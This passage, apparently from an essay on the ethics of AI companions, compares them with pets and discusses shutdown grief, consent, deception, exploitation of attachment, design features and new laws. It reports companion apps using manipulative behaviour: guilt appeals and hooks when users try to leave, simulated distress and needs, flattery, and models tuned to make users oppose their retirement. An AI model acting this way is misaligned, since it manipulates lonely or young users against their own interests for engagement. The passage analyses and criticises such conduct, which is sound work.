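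None of this research shows how many users develop prolonged grief disorder. De Freitas's group counted words in posts and collected ratings of imagined losses, and Banks collected descriptions from people who chose to answer. If researchers asked users Hyland and Calvache's questions about symptoms and daily functioning six months after a shutdown, they could properly compare the results with those for pets.

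### How these losses differ from a pet's death

An owner who has a sick cat put down may feel guilty, but the owner made the decision, usually for the cat's sake. Users of AI companions rarely have that responsibility or control. The company usually makes the decision, so users have someone to be angry with, and they may never learn whether its reasons were legal, commercial or related to safety. After Replika's change, posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

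A company can also reverse its decision to change or withdraw a companion. Replika later let users return to the earlier version, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a time. Unlike an owner whose dog has died, someone who has lost an AI companion can therefore reasonably hope and campaign for its return. Users who succeed benefit, but that hope may make it harder for the others to accept the loss.

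Neither pet owners nor users of AI companions can count on a warning before a loss. Some pets decline over months, but others die in accidents. Replika gave no notice, whereas OpenAI had publicised GPT-5 beforehand. Negative posts rose less for ChatGPT than for Replika, but the notice may not be the reason, because Replika's users were also more likely to be in an intimate relationship with the product. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that users can also lose a companion for more ordinary reasons, such as the developer going bankrupt or the user no longer being able to afford the subscription.

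Pets die one at a time, but a shutdown affects all of a companion's users at once. The Next Web reports that Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May, though nobody has published how many of them had a companion. If one million did, and 1% of those were severely distressed (both numbers are invented), ten thousand people would have needed help in the same week. But people who share a loss can find others who understand it, as Soulmate's users did when they supported each other in online forums.

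When a pet dies, its owner also has a chance to decide whether to get another. An AI companion has no natural lifespan, so its user may never be prompted to decide whether to continue, and a company that earns money from the bond has no reason to encourage the user to reconsider it.

### Designing a better ending

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, argues that no platform has deliberately designed how relationships with AI companions end. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, lists the paper's proposals: companies should explain what is changing and whether it is permanent, give advance notice, wind the companion down gradually, let users keep readable copies of their conversations, and offer a farewell. The proposals resemble good end-of-life veterinary care, in which owners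 know what to expect, have time for a last good day with the animal and may keep a paw print.

Advance notice of a shutdown has the clearest practical value. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about an AI shutdown, explains that the time between announcement and closure lets users save information, discuss substitutes and plan a move to another service. Too long a notice period might prolong the dread, as a long wait can for the owner of a dying dog, and there is little evidence on the best length.

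A company can't always wait, though. If a companion is encouraging users to harm themselves, the company should fix it that day and explain afterwards. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that sudden withdrawal may pose a more extreme risk to the small number of users with delusional attachments. The same article describes distress after a sudden withdrawal as expected, and as a consumer protection issue. This seems right, since a person who grieves after a company removes something it encouraged them to love isn't necessarily ill.

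Giving users copies of their conversations costs a company little and is hard to object to. Doubao gave users three months to save what was left, while Qwen's users lost access to their earlier conversations at the shutdown. A saved conversation can serve as a keepsake, like a dead dog's collar. A user can also feed it into another system to recreate the companion, so the company can't control whether users use copies to remember the relationship or to continue it.

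A farewell could help some users but should be optional, since fewer than half of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to say goodbye. A character that says it is afraid to die would exploit the user's urge to protect it, just as appeals to the user not to leave do, but in this case the user can't save it. A farewell that plainly says the conversations are ending and gives the user a chance to look back on them would avoid this.

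Restoring the old version is the most disputed remedy. In the experiment on cold updates, the option to go back reduced expected mourning by about 12 points, but mourning remained well above the level for no change. The participants were only imagining their immediate reactions, so the experiment can't show whether people who get a companion back are better off six months later.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues advise against repeatedly trying to resurrect an earlier version of a companion, and think companies should help users turn to new activities and relationships. Their concern is illustrated by a case in Sixth Tone of a woman named Chen, who had built a companion on Doubao modelled on a former partner. The companion made her cling harder to the past, and she came to value it above her real memories of the relationship. After the shutdown she moved her data to another app and paid for a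 new version elsewhere, but it never felt the same, and she would still pay to have the original back.

One case can't show that restoring a companion usually prolongs attachment, and prolonging an attachment is bad only if the attachment is bad for the person. Someone who has twenty pleasant minutes a day with an AI companion loses something when it goes, and gains nothing obvious from being made to move on. The objection to restoring a companion is stronger when the company changed it because it was harmful. According to Boles, GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than the model it replaced, so some of the warmth that users wanted back may have been flattery.

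Attachment can make an unsafe product harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A reasonable compromise is to restore an old version only if it is safe, and to announce its closing date when restoring it. This belatedly gives users the notice that GPT-4o and Replika users should have had before they lost the old versions.

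Companies retire models often, so they could test these measures. They could randomly give some users one month's notice and others three, or offer half of them a farewell, and measure grief and daily functioning six months later. They can also prevent some of the grief. A company that expects to replace a model within a year or two shouldn't encourage anyone to think of it as a partner for life.

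## Consent and deception

An adult might want a bond with an AI companion even knowing that it may bring little lasting benefit and may end in grief, and the company could then say that the choice is the user's. The fifth premise of the argument from pets is that people can consent in this way. Their consent counts for less if they misunderstand what the companion is, or if the company works to make leaving harder. With pets there is also the animal to consider, since nobody asks for its consent.

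### What a user would have to agree to

Medical ethics has the most developed account of consent, which *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI assistants. Consent is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, is free from control by others, and knows the relevant facts.

To consent to becoming attached, a person would need to know the likely effects, including that relief from loneliness may fade within a day and that a stronger bond may not make them any healthier. They would also need to know that the company earns more if they stay and that it can change or close the product. And they would need to be able to withdraw, as patients in a medical trial can at any time without giving a reason. Several of the apps in De Freitas's audit instead sent pleading messages to users who tried to say goodbye.

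People who adopt a dog have usually met other owners, know that dogs die, and have some idea of what a vet costs. New users of AI companions have much less common knowledge to draw on, so they depend more on what the company tells them.

Companies usually ask for consent once, when a user accepts the terms of service. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often don't read the terms, and can't foresee at the start everything they will use an assistant for. Attachment makes this problem worse because someone who agreed only to get help with a spreadsheet can become attached through ordinary use, without ever deciding to. Manzini and colleagues therefore want research on how to renew consent over time without wearing users out with requests.

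### When attachment changes what a person wants

Suppose a man starts using an AI companion in January and tells himself that he will stop if he begins to see less of his friends. By June he sees less of them, but he is attached to the companion and no longer minds. He is still free to withdraw, but the product has changed the preferences that would have led him to. Manzini and colleagues describe a similar worry about recommender systems, which may have an incentive to shift people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

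People accept that other relationships change what they want. Someone who would never have cancelled a holiday for an animal may do it gladly a year after adopting a dog, and a new friend can change a person's tastes and opinions. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know in advance what parenthood will be like for them, partly because having a child changes what they care about. Few would conclude that nobody can consent to becoming a parent. If a change in preferences were enough to invalidate consent, people couldn't consent to many of the best things in their lives.

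This reply works against the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't account for who causes the change and why. A company, unlike a puppy, can profit from learning which messages keep someone talking. The real needs of a child or a dog also justify a bond that is hard to break, while an AI companion's simulated needs don't.

A fairer test is whether the user would have accepted the method of influence if the company had explained it at the start. In an excerpt from *The New Breed* published by Literary Hub, Kate Darling describes an early Fitbit activity tracker that displayed a flower, which grew as its wearer walked more. The flower worked on people's urge to nurture, but someone who bought a Fitbit to walk more could happily agree to that. A lonely person might likewise agree to a companion with a warm manner and a good memory, but they would be much less likely to agree to messages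 meant to make them feel guilty about going to bed. The company would have to ask people before they became attached, because an attached user may approve of almost anything that produced the attachment.

### Children and people with dementia

Young children can't give informed consent, so parents decide for them. Parents who get a dog can watch how it behaves with the child and step in if something goes wrong. Months of private conversation on a phone are much harder to supervise. When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in 2023, it complained partly that the company had no proper way to check users' ages, so the company couldn't tell when it needed a parent's permission.

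In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) cite a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot over five months at a day-care centre. They worry that a child will confide in an internet-connected toy without realising that a company could use those secrets to influence what the child buys. They also fear that children will come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them and puts up with their selfishness. They accept that this is speculative, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment that replaced a child's friends with robots.

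Teenagers are harder to classify. A fifteen-year-old may understand that a companion is software and still misjudge how two years of nightly conversations will affect their friendships. Their enthusiasm for the product doesn't establish informed consent, and a parent's permission counts for little if the parent doesn't know how the product encourages attachment.

People with dementia may once have been able to consent, and their families often know what they would have wanted. Sharkey and Sharkey describe care homes that give residents baby dolls for comfort. Some residents come to believe that the doll is a real baby, though its makers only meant to produce a toy. They try to feed it and offer to give up their bed for it. The comfort may be worth the false belief, particularly for someone who can't be talked out of it, but somebody has to make sure that the resident doesn't go without a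 bed because of it.

Residents can also refuse a robot even if they can't give formal consent. Weirsøe (2019) describes Gertrud, an 89-year-old with dementia in a Danish nursing home, who stroked and talked to the robot seal Paro. An elderly man in the same home was furious when staff offered it to him, because he felt they were looking down on him by giving him a soft toy. *Ethical Considerations Regarding the Use of Social Robots in the Fourth Age* recommends judging their use case by case. That seems right, since the same seal comforted one person and humiliated another. But the people who judge may not be impartial. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that relatives may visit less if they think a robot is meeting someone's need for company.

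### Sparrow's argument about robot pets

Sony's robot dog AIBO prompted the best-known argument that artificial companions deceive people. Sony's marketing called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, replied that giving such robots to lonely old people as companions was misguided and unethical. His argument has five steps:

1. The most important benefits of having a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences of its own. It can share things with its owner, need care and return affection.
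2. A robot has no experiences, so it can only imitate such a relationship.
3. People can therefore get these benefits from a robot only by mistaking it, consciously or unconsciously, for something that cares about them.
4. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately. They breach it when a delusion leads them to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
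5. Companies act wrongly if they design robots with the intention that people will make this mistake, and may act wrongly if they merely foresee it.

Sparrow accepts that robots may one day give people all the feelings that real animals do, but he denies that those feelings are worth having without the relationship. He imagines connecting elderly people in a drab nursing home to a machine that convinces them they are going to parties and skiing. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the residents were willing. He adds that if contentment were all that mattered, it would be simpler to give lonely people mood-altering drugs. He does not object to a robot dog as entertainment, like a television.

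The third step is the easiest to test, because it implies that people who know the truth won't benefit much. In De Freitas's fifteen-minute experiment, people who knew they were talking to an AI still became less lonely. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that users of Replika and ChatGPT formed bonds with chatbots that they said lacked "real" human qualities. According to PRISM's *The Illusion of Consciousness in AI Companionship*, many people who mourned GPT-4o said they were fully aware that it wasn't conscious.

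Other users do seem to be mistaken. In *All too human?*, Shevlin cites a study in which two-thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was conscious. He distinguishes sincere attributions of feeling from "ironic" ones, in which users knowingly make believe. He thinks many users of AI companions are sincere, partly because they were devastated when Replika removed erotic role-play. But devastation is a poor guide to what somebody believes, since some people grieved for GPT-4o while knowing what it was.

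Sparrow argues that if users really love a robot as they would love a pet, they must unconsciously believe that it loves them back, even if they say they know it doesn't. This claim is hard to test because it treats the love itself as proof of the hidden belief.

A simpler explanation is that people respond to AI companions as they do to fictional characters. Readers cry over characters in novels without believing that they exist. *A fictional dualism model of social robots* (Sweeney, 2021) suggests that a social robot is a machine with a fictional character laid over it. The designers supply some of the character and the user imagines the rest, much as a child does with a teddy bear. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) extends this idea to what users imagine an AI is doing while they are away. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*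 (Rodogno, 2016) uses similar ideas to reject the claim that affection for robot pets is sentimental.

If these philosophers are right, a user can feel cared for without being deluded. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that this doesn't make the relationship safe. A chatbot can advise a user to leave her actual husband, which a character in a novel can't do. Vennells, reporting on a 2026 paper by the philosopher Tom Roberts, writes that a chatbot's friendly manner makes people less critical of what it tells them about the real world. Users can also come to believe what they at first only imagined. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking AI made people more likely to think that AI is conscious, so a company can encourage the mistake that worries Sparrow.

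Shevlin suggests regularly reminding users that the system isn't human and has no mind. *The Precautionary Approach to AI* (Blog of the APA, 2025) goes further and proposes that chatbots should object when people talk to them as if they were conscious. Such reminders could help people who are mistaken about what the companion is, but they would do little for someone who already knows it is software and is attached to it anyway.

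### When owners overestimate a pet's love

Pet owners make mistakes about their animals too. Many believe that a dog looks guilty because it knows it has misbehaved. Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dog cognition, tested this in 2009 by sometimes misleading owners about whether their dog had eaten a forbidden treat. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat. Someone who thinks a tortoise adores them is probably even more mistaken. If being wrong about an animal's love made the relationship worthless, many people's relationships with their pets would be worthless.

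Sparrow could reply that a tortoise at least has experiences and needs, so feeding it does it good, whatever it feels about its owner. Pets can give people both love and something to look after, and an owner who is wrong about the love still has an animal to look after. If AI companions feel nothing, their users are not loved and have nothing to look after.

In a later paper, *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot reveals a vice, but that kindness to one deserves no praise. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, questions this asymmetry, partly by asking how much illusion it takes to stop kindness from being a virtue. Someone who is patient with an AI companion may become more patient, but the companion doesn't benefit.

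Simulated need is harder to defend than simulated listening. Talking through a bad day with a companion may give a user a clearer view of it and a sensible reply, even if the companion doesn't understand or care. But if a user stays up because the companion claims to be lonely, the user loses an hour's sleep and nobody benefits.

Other replies accept that users may be mistaken but doubt that this matters much. In a 2012 response to Sparrow, summarised by PhilArchive, Russell Blackford argues that people may need some misapprehensions to be healthy and successful, and that it is unclear how strongly morality requires them to seek the truth. Sparrow partly agrees. He calls the duty weak and notes that people perform better at some tasks when they overrate their own abilities. According to a summary by Lancaster University, Coeckelbergh had earlier compared relationships with robots to children's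 relationships with dolls and adults' relationships with pets. Meyer, in *Can Chatbot Friendships Make Us Happy?*, thinks a chatbot friend that understands its user is an illusion at present, but he doesn't count a bond with a dog as true friendship either. A relationship can therefore be good for someone without being a friendship, so AI companions may still offer some benefit.

Sharkey and Sharkey think that deception by robots is wrong when it harms people or society, and that it can happen without anyone intending it. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom they criticise, see deception only where a design is meant to convince people that a robot is a real human or animal. Under that definition, almost every AI companion that admits to being software would count as non-deceptive, including one that claims to have cried while its user was at work.

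Harm is the better test, and it makes the question depend on evidence about effects, but it can't be the only test. A company that has its companion falsely say it couldn't sleep, to keep a subscriber from cancelling, treats the subscriber with contempt even if he comes to no harm.

### How a seller can exploit attachment

Users who know exactly what an AI companion is can still be wrong about whose interests it serves. Shevlin points out that people who see an AI as a friend or lover may follow its advice on what to buy without realising that somebody paid for the recommendation.

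Darling is more worried about the price of the companion itself. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI assistant and panics when it briefly goes offline. Darling imagines the company telling him then that he must buy a $20,000 upgrade or lose the assistant, and thinks he would hand over his savings. Her real example is a later version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, which cost $2,899.99 and relied on Sony's servers for part of its memory and behaviour. The first three years of the service were free, and Sony had not announced what it would cost afterwards. Darling asked whether the price would reflect the cost of the servers or what a family would pay to keep its robot dog alive.

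The economics are simple:

highest price a user will pay = price of an equally good rival + what the user would pay to avoid losing this particular companion

In a made-up example, a rival costs $10 a month and the user would pay another $40 to avoid starting again with a stranger, so the company can charge up to $50. If it deepens the bond, it can charge more without improving the service. Competition may keep prices low for new users, who aren't attached yet, but it does much less for those who already are.

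Businesses exploit love of animals too. Darling mentions the Victorian thieves who held dogs for ransom, and the $37 billion that Americans spent on pet food and treats in 2019. But a dog owner who thinks the vet charges too much can go to another vet. The user of an AI companion usually can't move it to another company, because the company that sets the price also controls whether the companion continues to exist.

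Better information wouldn't solve this problem. Darling notes that people who understand exactly what is happening might still be willing to go bankrupt over a social robot, so she doesn't want to leave the matter to the free market.

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, set out what a relationship with an AI assistant needs in order to be appropriate. They start from four values in human relationships:

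| Value | Condition | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The burdens should not consistently outweigh the benefits | Test for harmful output and bad advice, and study long-term effects |
| Flourishing | Users should have room to grow | Consider limits on personalisation and time, and weigh long-term interests against immediate wants |
| Autonomy | Users should be able to choose freely and with the relevant facts | Never design for emotional dependence, and test for it even when it is unintended |
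| Care | Developers should meet needs that users rely on them to meet | Reduce the harm if a service ends, and work with users and experts |

The condition about care is the least familiar. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a visually impaired person who turns down a place on a support programme because an AI assistant already helps them get around. If the company then withdraws the assistant, the person loses both. They argue that a developer who lets people become dependent takes on duties beyond those of an ordinary seller, and they apply the same reasoning to needs for love and companionship. The company behind an AI companion has a duty to look after the user, whereas a pet owner is the one who must look after the animal.

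These conditions don't rule out eliciting attachment. Manzini and colleagues regard some emotional attachment as harmless, like a child's attachment to a toy, and object when it becomes difficult or impossible to part with the technology, though they also say that an assistant shouldn't lead users to believe that it missed them. But many of their recommendations call for further research, and they don't say how a company should tell when a harmless attachment is turning into dependence.

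### Whether the companion has to consent

No dog agrees to be bred, sold or neutered. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks this makes keeping pets wrong, however kind the owner. The law treats pets as property, so their interests count only as far as their owners choose, and people have bred them to depend on humans for everything. Francione and his co-author Anna Charlton live with rescued dogs and think people should care for the pets that already exist, but they would end pet breeding even if that meant no more dogs.

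Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka reject this conclusion in *Zoopolis* (2011). They agree that people treat domesticated animals unjustly, but they don't think dependence is degrading, since every human depends on others at some stage of life. Preventing all domesticated animals from reproducing would itself require a great deal of coercion. They would instead make these animals members of a shared community, with a right to medical care and people to represent their interests. They believe animals can express what they want to humans who know them well, so an animal that can't sign a contract can still show whether it likes how it lives.

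If Francione is right, the argument from pets compares AI companions with a practice that people ought to end. But he objects to what pet keeping does to animals, so his objection applies to AI companions only if they have interests too. Bryson (2010) argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that robots are simply property, and that treating them as human leads people to make bad decisions about resources and responsibility.

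AI companies disagree about whether AI systems have moral status. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models do, and in October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot (December 2026), he also considers it very dangerous to protect their welfare, because models that have learned in training that their welfare matters will be hard to control.

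Whether a companion has feelings also affects Sparrow's argument. He accepts that his argument would no longer apply if a robot acquired a real personality, and that loving it would then presumably not be wrong. But the company would be selling someone who had been made to love the customer and could not leave. Donaldson and Kymlicka's demands would apply to that companion at least as strongly as they do to a dog. If a companion has no feelings, the company does not wrong it by selling it, but should not tell the buyer that the companion cares about them.

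## Which design features to allow, limit or forbid

Companies can drop some features of an AI companion and keep others. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* accordingly defines a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would have been with no companion or with a more responsibly designed one. A lonely man may be better off with a companion that pleads with him to stay than with no companion, but the pleading still harms him if the same companion would do him more good without it.

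### Three positions on eliciting attachment

People who favour designing for attachment tend to have in mind users who have nobody else. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of Replika, argued in a 2024 TED talk that AI companions could relieve loneliness if companies optimised them for human flourishing rather than engagement. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) reports that the UK Council for Psychotherapy has called on governments to develop public AI companions to ease the load on health services. It also cites figures showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment on the NHS. For someone on that list, the alternative to an AI companion may be an evening alone. If people only confide in something they feel close to, they may need to feel attached to a companion before it can help them.

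That is a good argument for letting isolated people have companions, but a weaker one for making the bond as strong as possible. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer AI made people more attached without improving their health. But the participants were ordinary British adults, and the result might differ for people who have nobody to talk to.

Others would permit attachment but not pursue it. Manzini and colleagues take roughly this view. So did Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, when she wrote in June 2025 that ChatGPT should be warm and helpful without trying to form emotional bonds. Attachment often grows out of ordinary use, so preventing it might mean making AI unpleasant to talk to. But a company that tries to increase attachment puts its interest in keeping a customer ahead of what the customer came for.

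The difficulty with this position is that outsiders can't see what a company is pursuing, and a model can become relationship-seeking without anybody intending it. For the promise to mean something, the company would have to measure users' attachment after each update and respond if it rose without benefiting them.

Microsoft's Suleyman argued in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, that companies should not build AI that seems conscious, for example by claiming to have feelings or desires. This would remove some of the features that invite attachment. If a stronger bond brings no measurable benefit, users would lose little without these features. Users also find it hard to protect themselves once they are attached. But removing too much would make chatbots less comforting, since a caring chatbot relieved loneliness more than a formal one did. It wouldn't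 prevent attachment either, because some people fall in love with plain assistants.

De Freitas takes a middle position. He thinks attachment can be good for people, and that companies should keep the features that make it secure: consistent availability, validation and empathic responses. He wants them to end abrupt updates and inconsistent responses to crises, which make a companion unreliable. He also wants them to remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and descriptions of physically restraining the user, which exploit the user's urge to give care. He suggests that auditors ask whether a feature appeals to the user's need for comfort or urge to give care, and whether it supports the user or makes leaving harder.

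This is the most practical of the proposals, because an auditor can find a guilt appeal in a transcript without knowing what the company intended. It needs two amendments. First, validation should stop short of endorsing a user's delusions. Second, the proposal should cover tactics that work through curiosity rather than a need for comfort or an urge to give care. The most effective farewell tactic in De Freitas's own experiment, hinting at one more thing to say, worked this way, and an auditor would catch it only by asking the question about leaving.

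De Freitas also suggests that appeals for care may work especially well on adolescents and on older people who have lost family or pets. A widow whose dog has died may miss having someone to look after, so she could welcome a companion that seems to need her, and its maker could easily exploit that.

### The features one by one

The judgements in the last column are for adults.

| Feature | Effect on attachment | Benefit or harm | Strength of evidence | Precedent in pets | Judgement |
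|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Little over a month | Saves repetition; losing it can feel like losing the companion | Weak | Partial: a dog knows its owner but can't store secrets | Allow, under the user's control |
| Warmth | Increases it | Brief relief from loneliness, but no better health after a month | Fairly strong in the short term | Yes | Allow, but don't tune it for engagement |
| Simulated emotion | Probably increases it | May mislead people about whether AI is conscious | Moderate, but tested only together with warmth | No: animals have feelings of their own | Limit to fiction the user asks for |
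| Claims of a life or needs | Probably increases it | Guilt and worry in some users | Weak: mainly users' accounts | No: a pet's needs are real | Forbid outside such fiction |
| Notifications inviting the user back | Unknown | May interrupt sleep or company | Very weak | Slight: a dog asks for a walk it needs | Off unless the user turns them on |
| Reminders to take a break, or that it is AI | Probably little | Correct some mistakes | Weak | None | Allow, but don't rely on them |
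| Appeals and hooks at farewell | Unknown | Keep people talking after they meant to stop | Strong on time, weak on lasting harm | Slight: a dog may whine at the door | Forbid |
| Encouragement of human contact | Unknown | Might reduce displacement | Weak | Yes, by accident, on walks | Encourage and test |

Nobody knows which part of a warm manner makes people attached. The steering vector in Kirk and colleagues' trial changed kindness, simulated feelings and personal disclosures together. A company could separate two of these by randomly giving users one of four versions of its companion, with kind or plain listening and with or without claims of feeling. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it would need roughly:

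users with each feature = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

Suppose a company wants to detect a 3-point difference in separation distress on a 100-point scale, and scores have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). It would need about 1,100 users whose companion listens kindly and 1,100 whose companion does not. The company could use the same 2,200 people to test claims of feeling, by having the companion make such claims to half of each group. A company with millions of users could easily recruit that many. If only the claims caused distress, it could drop them and keep the kind listening.

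A complete ban on simulated emotion would rule out a lot of harmless fiction. Most stories need characters with feelings, and a user who asks for a jealous pirate captain has chosen the jealousy. Simulated emotion becomes a problem when it affects what the user does outside the story. A sensible limit would let a character be jealous of other characters but forbid using that jealousy to influence when the user sleeps, whom they see or what they pay.

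Notifications are harder to judge because a user's own wishes can conflict. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one but also wants to quit. Similarly, a user may ask at noon for no messages after eleven, then want the companion back at midnight. The company should keep the noon setting in place, perhaps by delaying any change until the next day. It should allow a medicine reminder that the user set up, but forbid messages saying that the companion has been lonely.

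Reminders that the companion is a machine are truthful and easy to add, but they do little for people who already know it. Bennett School's commentary quotes a Reddit user who had no doubt that their relationship with an AI partner was real.

Farewells are the easiest feature to regulate, because the companion should simply say goodbye when the user does. The one exception is when the user's goodbye seems to signal suicide. The companion should then respond to the danger and point the user to help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also offers a kinder model for ending a relationship. In the 1990s, some well-kept Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left instead of dying.

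The case for encouraging human contact rests mostly on the displacement found in the French trial. That finding doesn't show that a prompt to ring a friend would reverse the displacement. A user with no friends might take the prompt as a rebuff, particularly if it comes every evening. Helping someone find a local choir or rehearse an awkward invitation would probably do more good than a standard message.

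### What companies promise and what they build

Character.AI has made the biggest change for minors. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would cap their chat time, starting at two hours a day. Teenagers could still use its characters to make things such as stories and videos, and adults kept the full product.

Also in October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It was concerned about exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, which is about 1.2 million people based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month.

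Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is. The aim is for people to return because they get something of value, not out of compulsion. Under the constitution, Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

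Microsoft's practice is more mixed than Suleyman's essay suggests. The company markets its Copilot assistant as an AI companion, and in October 2025 it gave Copilot a longer memory and Mico, an optional animated character that reacts to what users say. An assistant can have many features that invite affection without claiming to be conscious.

Replika openly sells a relationship, advertising itself as "the AI companion who cares". Kuyda is right to distinguish flourishing from engagement, but nearly a third of Replika's replies in the farewell audit were manipulative, which serves engagement.

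Other developers have gone further. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that XiaoIce's makers explicitly optimised it for engagement, and that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. When xAI released a flirtatious, sexually explicit companion in its Grok app, the iPhone version was reportedly rated suitable for children as young as 12.

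A published policy shows what a company wants its AI to do, which may differ from what the AI does after two hundred conversations with a lonely user. Independent audits repeated after every major update would be better evidence of how the AI behaves. States are already testing some of these promises in court. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

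### What the law restricts

Early laws on AI companions mostly dealt with disclosure and self-harm. Newer ones restrict the features that build a bond, mainly for minors.

| Law | In force | Attachment itself | Disclosure | Minors | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | No limits | If users could mistake it for a person | Break reminders every three hours | Protocol and crisis referrals |
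| California, SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027 | Limits for minors | Repeated notices to minors | Memory, notifications and time restricted | Crisis protocol for minors |
| New York, 2025 law | November 2025 | No limits | Regular notices to all users | No special rules | Protocol and crisis referrals |
| New York, 2026 law | January 2027 | Strict limits for minors | No deceiving minors about being a machine | The whole law | No promoting it to minors |
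| China, interim measures | July 2026 | Limits for all users | AI labels and reminders | No virtual partners or relatives | Must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| EU, AI Act | Manipulation ban February 2025; disclosure August 2026 | Only through the ban on harmful manipulation | Users must know it is AI | No harmful exploitation of age | No specific rule |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Its requirements would not stop a companion from telling a user, "I can't live without you." Governor Gavin Newsom signed it but vetoed a stricter bill on minors, arguing that the state could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using AI.

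A year later the California Legislature (2026) passed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest, or claiming a special understanding of the child. The companion also may not encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, discourage breaks or flatter excessively. By default, a child will get no push notifications and can use the companion for at most an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. OpenAI supports the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

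New York's new law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), goes further by listing twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. These include personal opinions, emotional appeals, flattery, unsolicited questions about the user's feelings, and outputs implying that the AI has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. The state's attorney general can add any other feature that simulates companionship. The law covers nearly any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for limited tools such as customer service bots.

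Jim Steyer, who runs the watchdog Common Sense Media, called New York's bill the strongest law of its kind in the country. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of its categories are broad or undefined, making it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would in effect ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates the bill's effect, since a chatbot can explain algebra without flattery. But a child who has had a horrible day could reasonably want a chatbot to ask about it.

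The American rules on memory go well beyond the evidence on attachment. California requires chatbots to keep memory off for minors unless a parent turns it on, with looser rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. New York forbids a chatbot to use anything personal that a minor told it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. Memory had little effect on attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the trial included only adults. California also restricts memory because of a separate concern that it could weaken a chatbot's safety measures.

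California exempts information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text does not. As written, it would stop a chatbot from taking into account that a fifteen-year-old said yesterday that she wanted to die. The attorney general or the legislature should add an exemption.

Both laws will also affect adults. In California, a company must either establish users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. In New York, it may offer the restricted features only to users it has verified are not minors. An adult who won't prove their age may therefore get a companion with no memory and no opinions. Neither law limits how hard a company can try to make a user attached once it knows the user is an adult.

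China's draft rules on human-like AI services, released in December 2025, were aimed at addiction and other psychological harms, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final version, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), bars providers from making it a goal to replace social interaction or induce dependence. Providers must let users leave promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there, which would outlaw the farewell tactics in De Freitas's audit. They must also remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use, let them copy their chat records, and give notice before closing a service, though the rules don't specify how much notice.

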